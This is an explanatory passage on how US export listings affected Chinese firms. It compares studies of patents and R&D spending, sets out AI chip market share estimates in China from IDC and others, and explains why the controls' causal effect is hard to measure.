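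*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary paper by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), found that when BIS listed a Chinese firm, the shares of its American suppliers fell and those of its Chinese suppliers rose. Investors seem to have expected the listing to hurt the American suppliers and help the Chinese ones.

The number of suppliers a firm has doesn't measure what they can supply. When Huawei moved its AI chips from TSMC to SMIC, it replaced one foundry with another, but its next chip was slower than the previous one.

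### Research spending and patents

Findings differ on whether a listing makes Chinese firms more innovative. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, found that listed firms filed fewer patents. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listed firms raised their research spending relative to their size, while Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase. *Economics & Politics* published their study in July 2026.

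| Study | Listed firms | Comparison | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms with patents, listed from 2013 to 2019 | Firms in the same sector with similar earlier patenting | 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when weighted by citations |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Manufacturers on the stock market | Unlisted manufacturers on the stock market | Research intensity up by 16.58% the next year |
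| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms with data for 2015 to 2022 | Matched unlisted firms | No increase in research spending or intensity |

Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it also rises when revenue falls. If a firm spends the same amount on research but loses 14% of its revenue, its research intensity rises by about 16%. Huawei's research intensity jumped this way in 2021, though its spending barely grew. The paper attributes the increase it found to government subsidies, changes in inventories and more willingness to take risks, but intensity alone cannot show whether firms spent more.

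Sanctioned firms could also be spending more on research while producing fewer patents. For example, a firm that redesigns a circuit board to avoid an American chip spends research money to recover a product it already had. But this does not settle the disagreement, because Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies from 2024 and 2025 that found positive effects on research or patenting.

The World Bank results suggest one explanation. The decline in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States, and other firms may have filed more. A sample with few American partnerships could therefore show an increase. The listing may not have caused all of the decline, because from 2018 the US Justice Department was prosecuting suspected Chinese espionage under its China Initiative, which discouraged scientists in both countries from working together.

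Patents are a poor measure of technical ability. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that internationally filed patent families capture only 1% of the patents filed in China, so a study of foreign filings misses nearly all of them. Companies also file abroad to protect sales. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese firms filed fewer patents overseas in restricted fields, and suggests that the shrinking American market had weakened their incentive to innovate. Much of what SMIC and CXMT most need to learn, such as how to raise yields, is factory know-how that never appears in a patent.

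### Who sells AI chips in China

Chinese makers now supply more than half of the AI chips sold in China, up from about one in seven in 2022. The market research firm IDC counts the chips shipped for data centres. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those for early 2026.

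| Period | Chips shipped | Nvidia | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1.1 million | 85% | About 14% |
| 2025 | About 4 million | 55% | 41% |
| First half of 2026 | About 2 million | 34% | At least 47%, probably about 62% |

The lower figure for 2026 is the sum of the shares held by Huawei (28%), Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (7%), Cambricon (5%), Baidu's Kunlunxin (4%) and Hygon (3%). AMD and smaller makers, several of them Chinese, share the remaining 19%. If AMD kept its 2025 share of 4%, Chinese makers had about 62%. This is consistent with *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

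Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell, but the market nearly quadrupled, so Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million chips to China in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022. Its shipments did not drop until 2026, when they fell to 678,000 in the first half, 44% fewer than a year earlier.

Even 678,000 is hard to explain, because hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by July and Nvidia said it was shut out of the data centre market. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300. The total may include dealers' old stock, workstation cards or smuggled chips.

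Other estimates differ widely. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), the brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the market in 2025 and expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8% in 2026. IDC's figure for Huawei was half of Bernstein's. In August, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported an even higher forecast for Chinese makers. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had about 95% before the controls, which implies a steeper decline than IDC's figures do, but he was arguing against the controls at the time.

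IDC counts units, not computing power or revenue, as Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) points out. A Huawei Ascend 950 therefore counts as much as an Nvidia H200, which has twice its processing performance. Despite Huawei's large share of the Chinese market, Epoch AI estimates that the company's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory alone.

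The change in market share cannot measure the effect of American controls, because Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips at the same time.

### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how the same Chinese firms would have developed without them. This is difficult because Chinese industrial policy began before the controls. Beijing set up its chip investment fund in 2014, and Chinese patent applications had been growing for decades, from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s to nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to Cao and colleagues. The share of Chinese patents with American co-inventors had also been falling since about 2012, well before most of the listings. Simply comparing Chinese firms before and after 2018 would therefore attribute to the controls changes that were already under way.

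Comparing listed with unlisted firms removes such national trends, but BIS does not choose firms at random. It lists companies because they are technically advanced, work for the military or are growing into a threat, as it said of Jinhua. Without a listing, such firms might have grown faster than others, in which case the estimates understate the damage. They are also the firms Beijing most wants to support, so subsidies may explain a rise in research spending after a listing. Researchers can match firms on revenue or past patents, but not on what officials in Washington and Beijing knew about them.

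Stockpiling distorts the timing of a ban's measured effects. If a company that normally buys 100 machines a year buys 150 in the year before an expected ban and 50 in the year after, its purchases fall by two-thirds from one year to the next, even though its two-year total is the same as usual. Its production may not suffer until the stock runs out. A study that ends early can therefore exaggerate what suppliers lost and miss most of what the customer will lose. Chinese chipmakers bought enough foreign machines and memory before the 2024 rules for both errors to be significant.

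The listings also affected the comparison firms. American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers too, and Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields as listed ones filed slightly fewer patents. Both effects make a listing look less harmful than it was. But some unlisted firms gained when their listed rivals struggled, as Xiaomi did when Huawei's phone sales collapsed, and this makes the harm look larger.

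Since October 2022, the US limits on AI chips have applied to every buyer in China, so researchers have no unaffected group of Chinese firms to use as a comparison. Comparing Zhipu, which is listed, with DeepSeek, which is not, could at most show what a listing adds to those limits. To measure the effect of the limits themselves, researchers have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought and made without them, which depends on what Beijing would have allowed.
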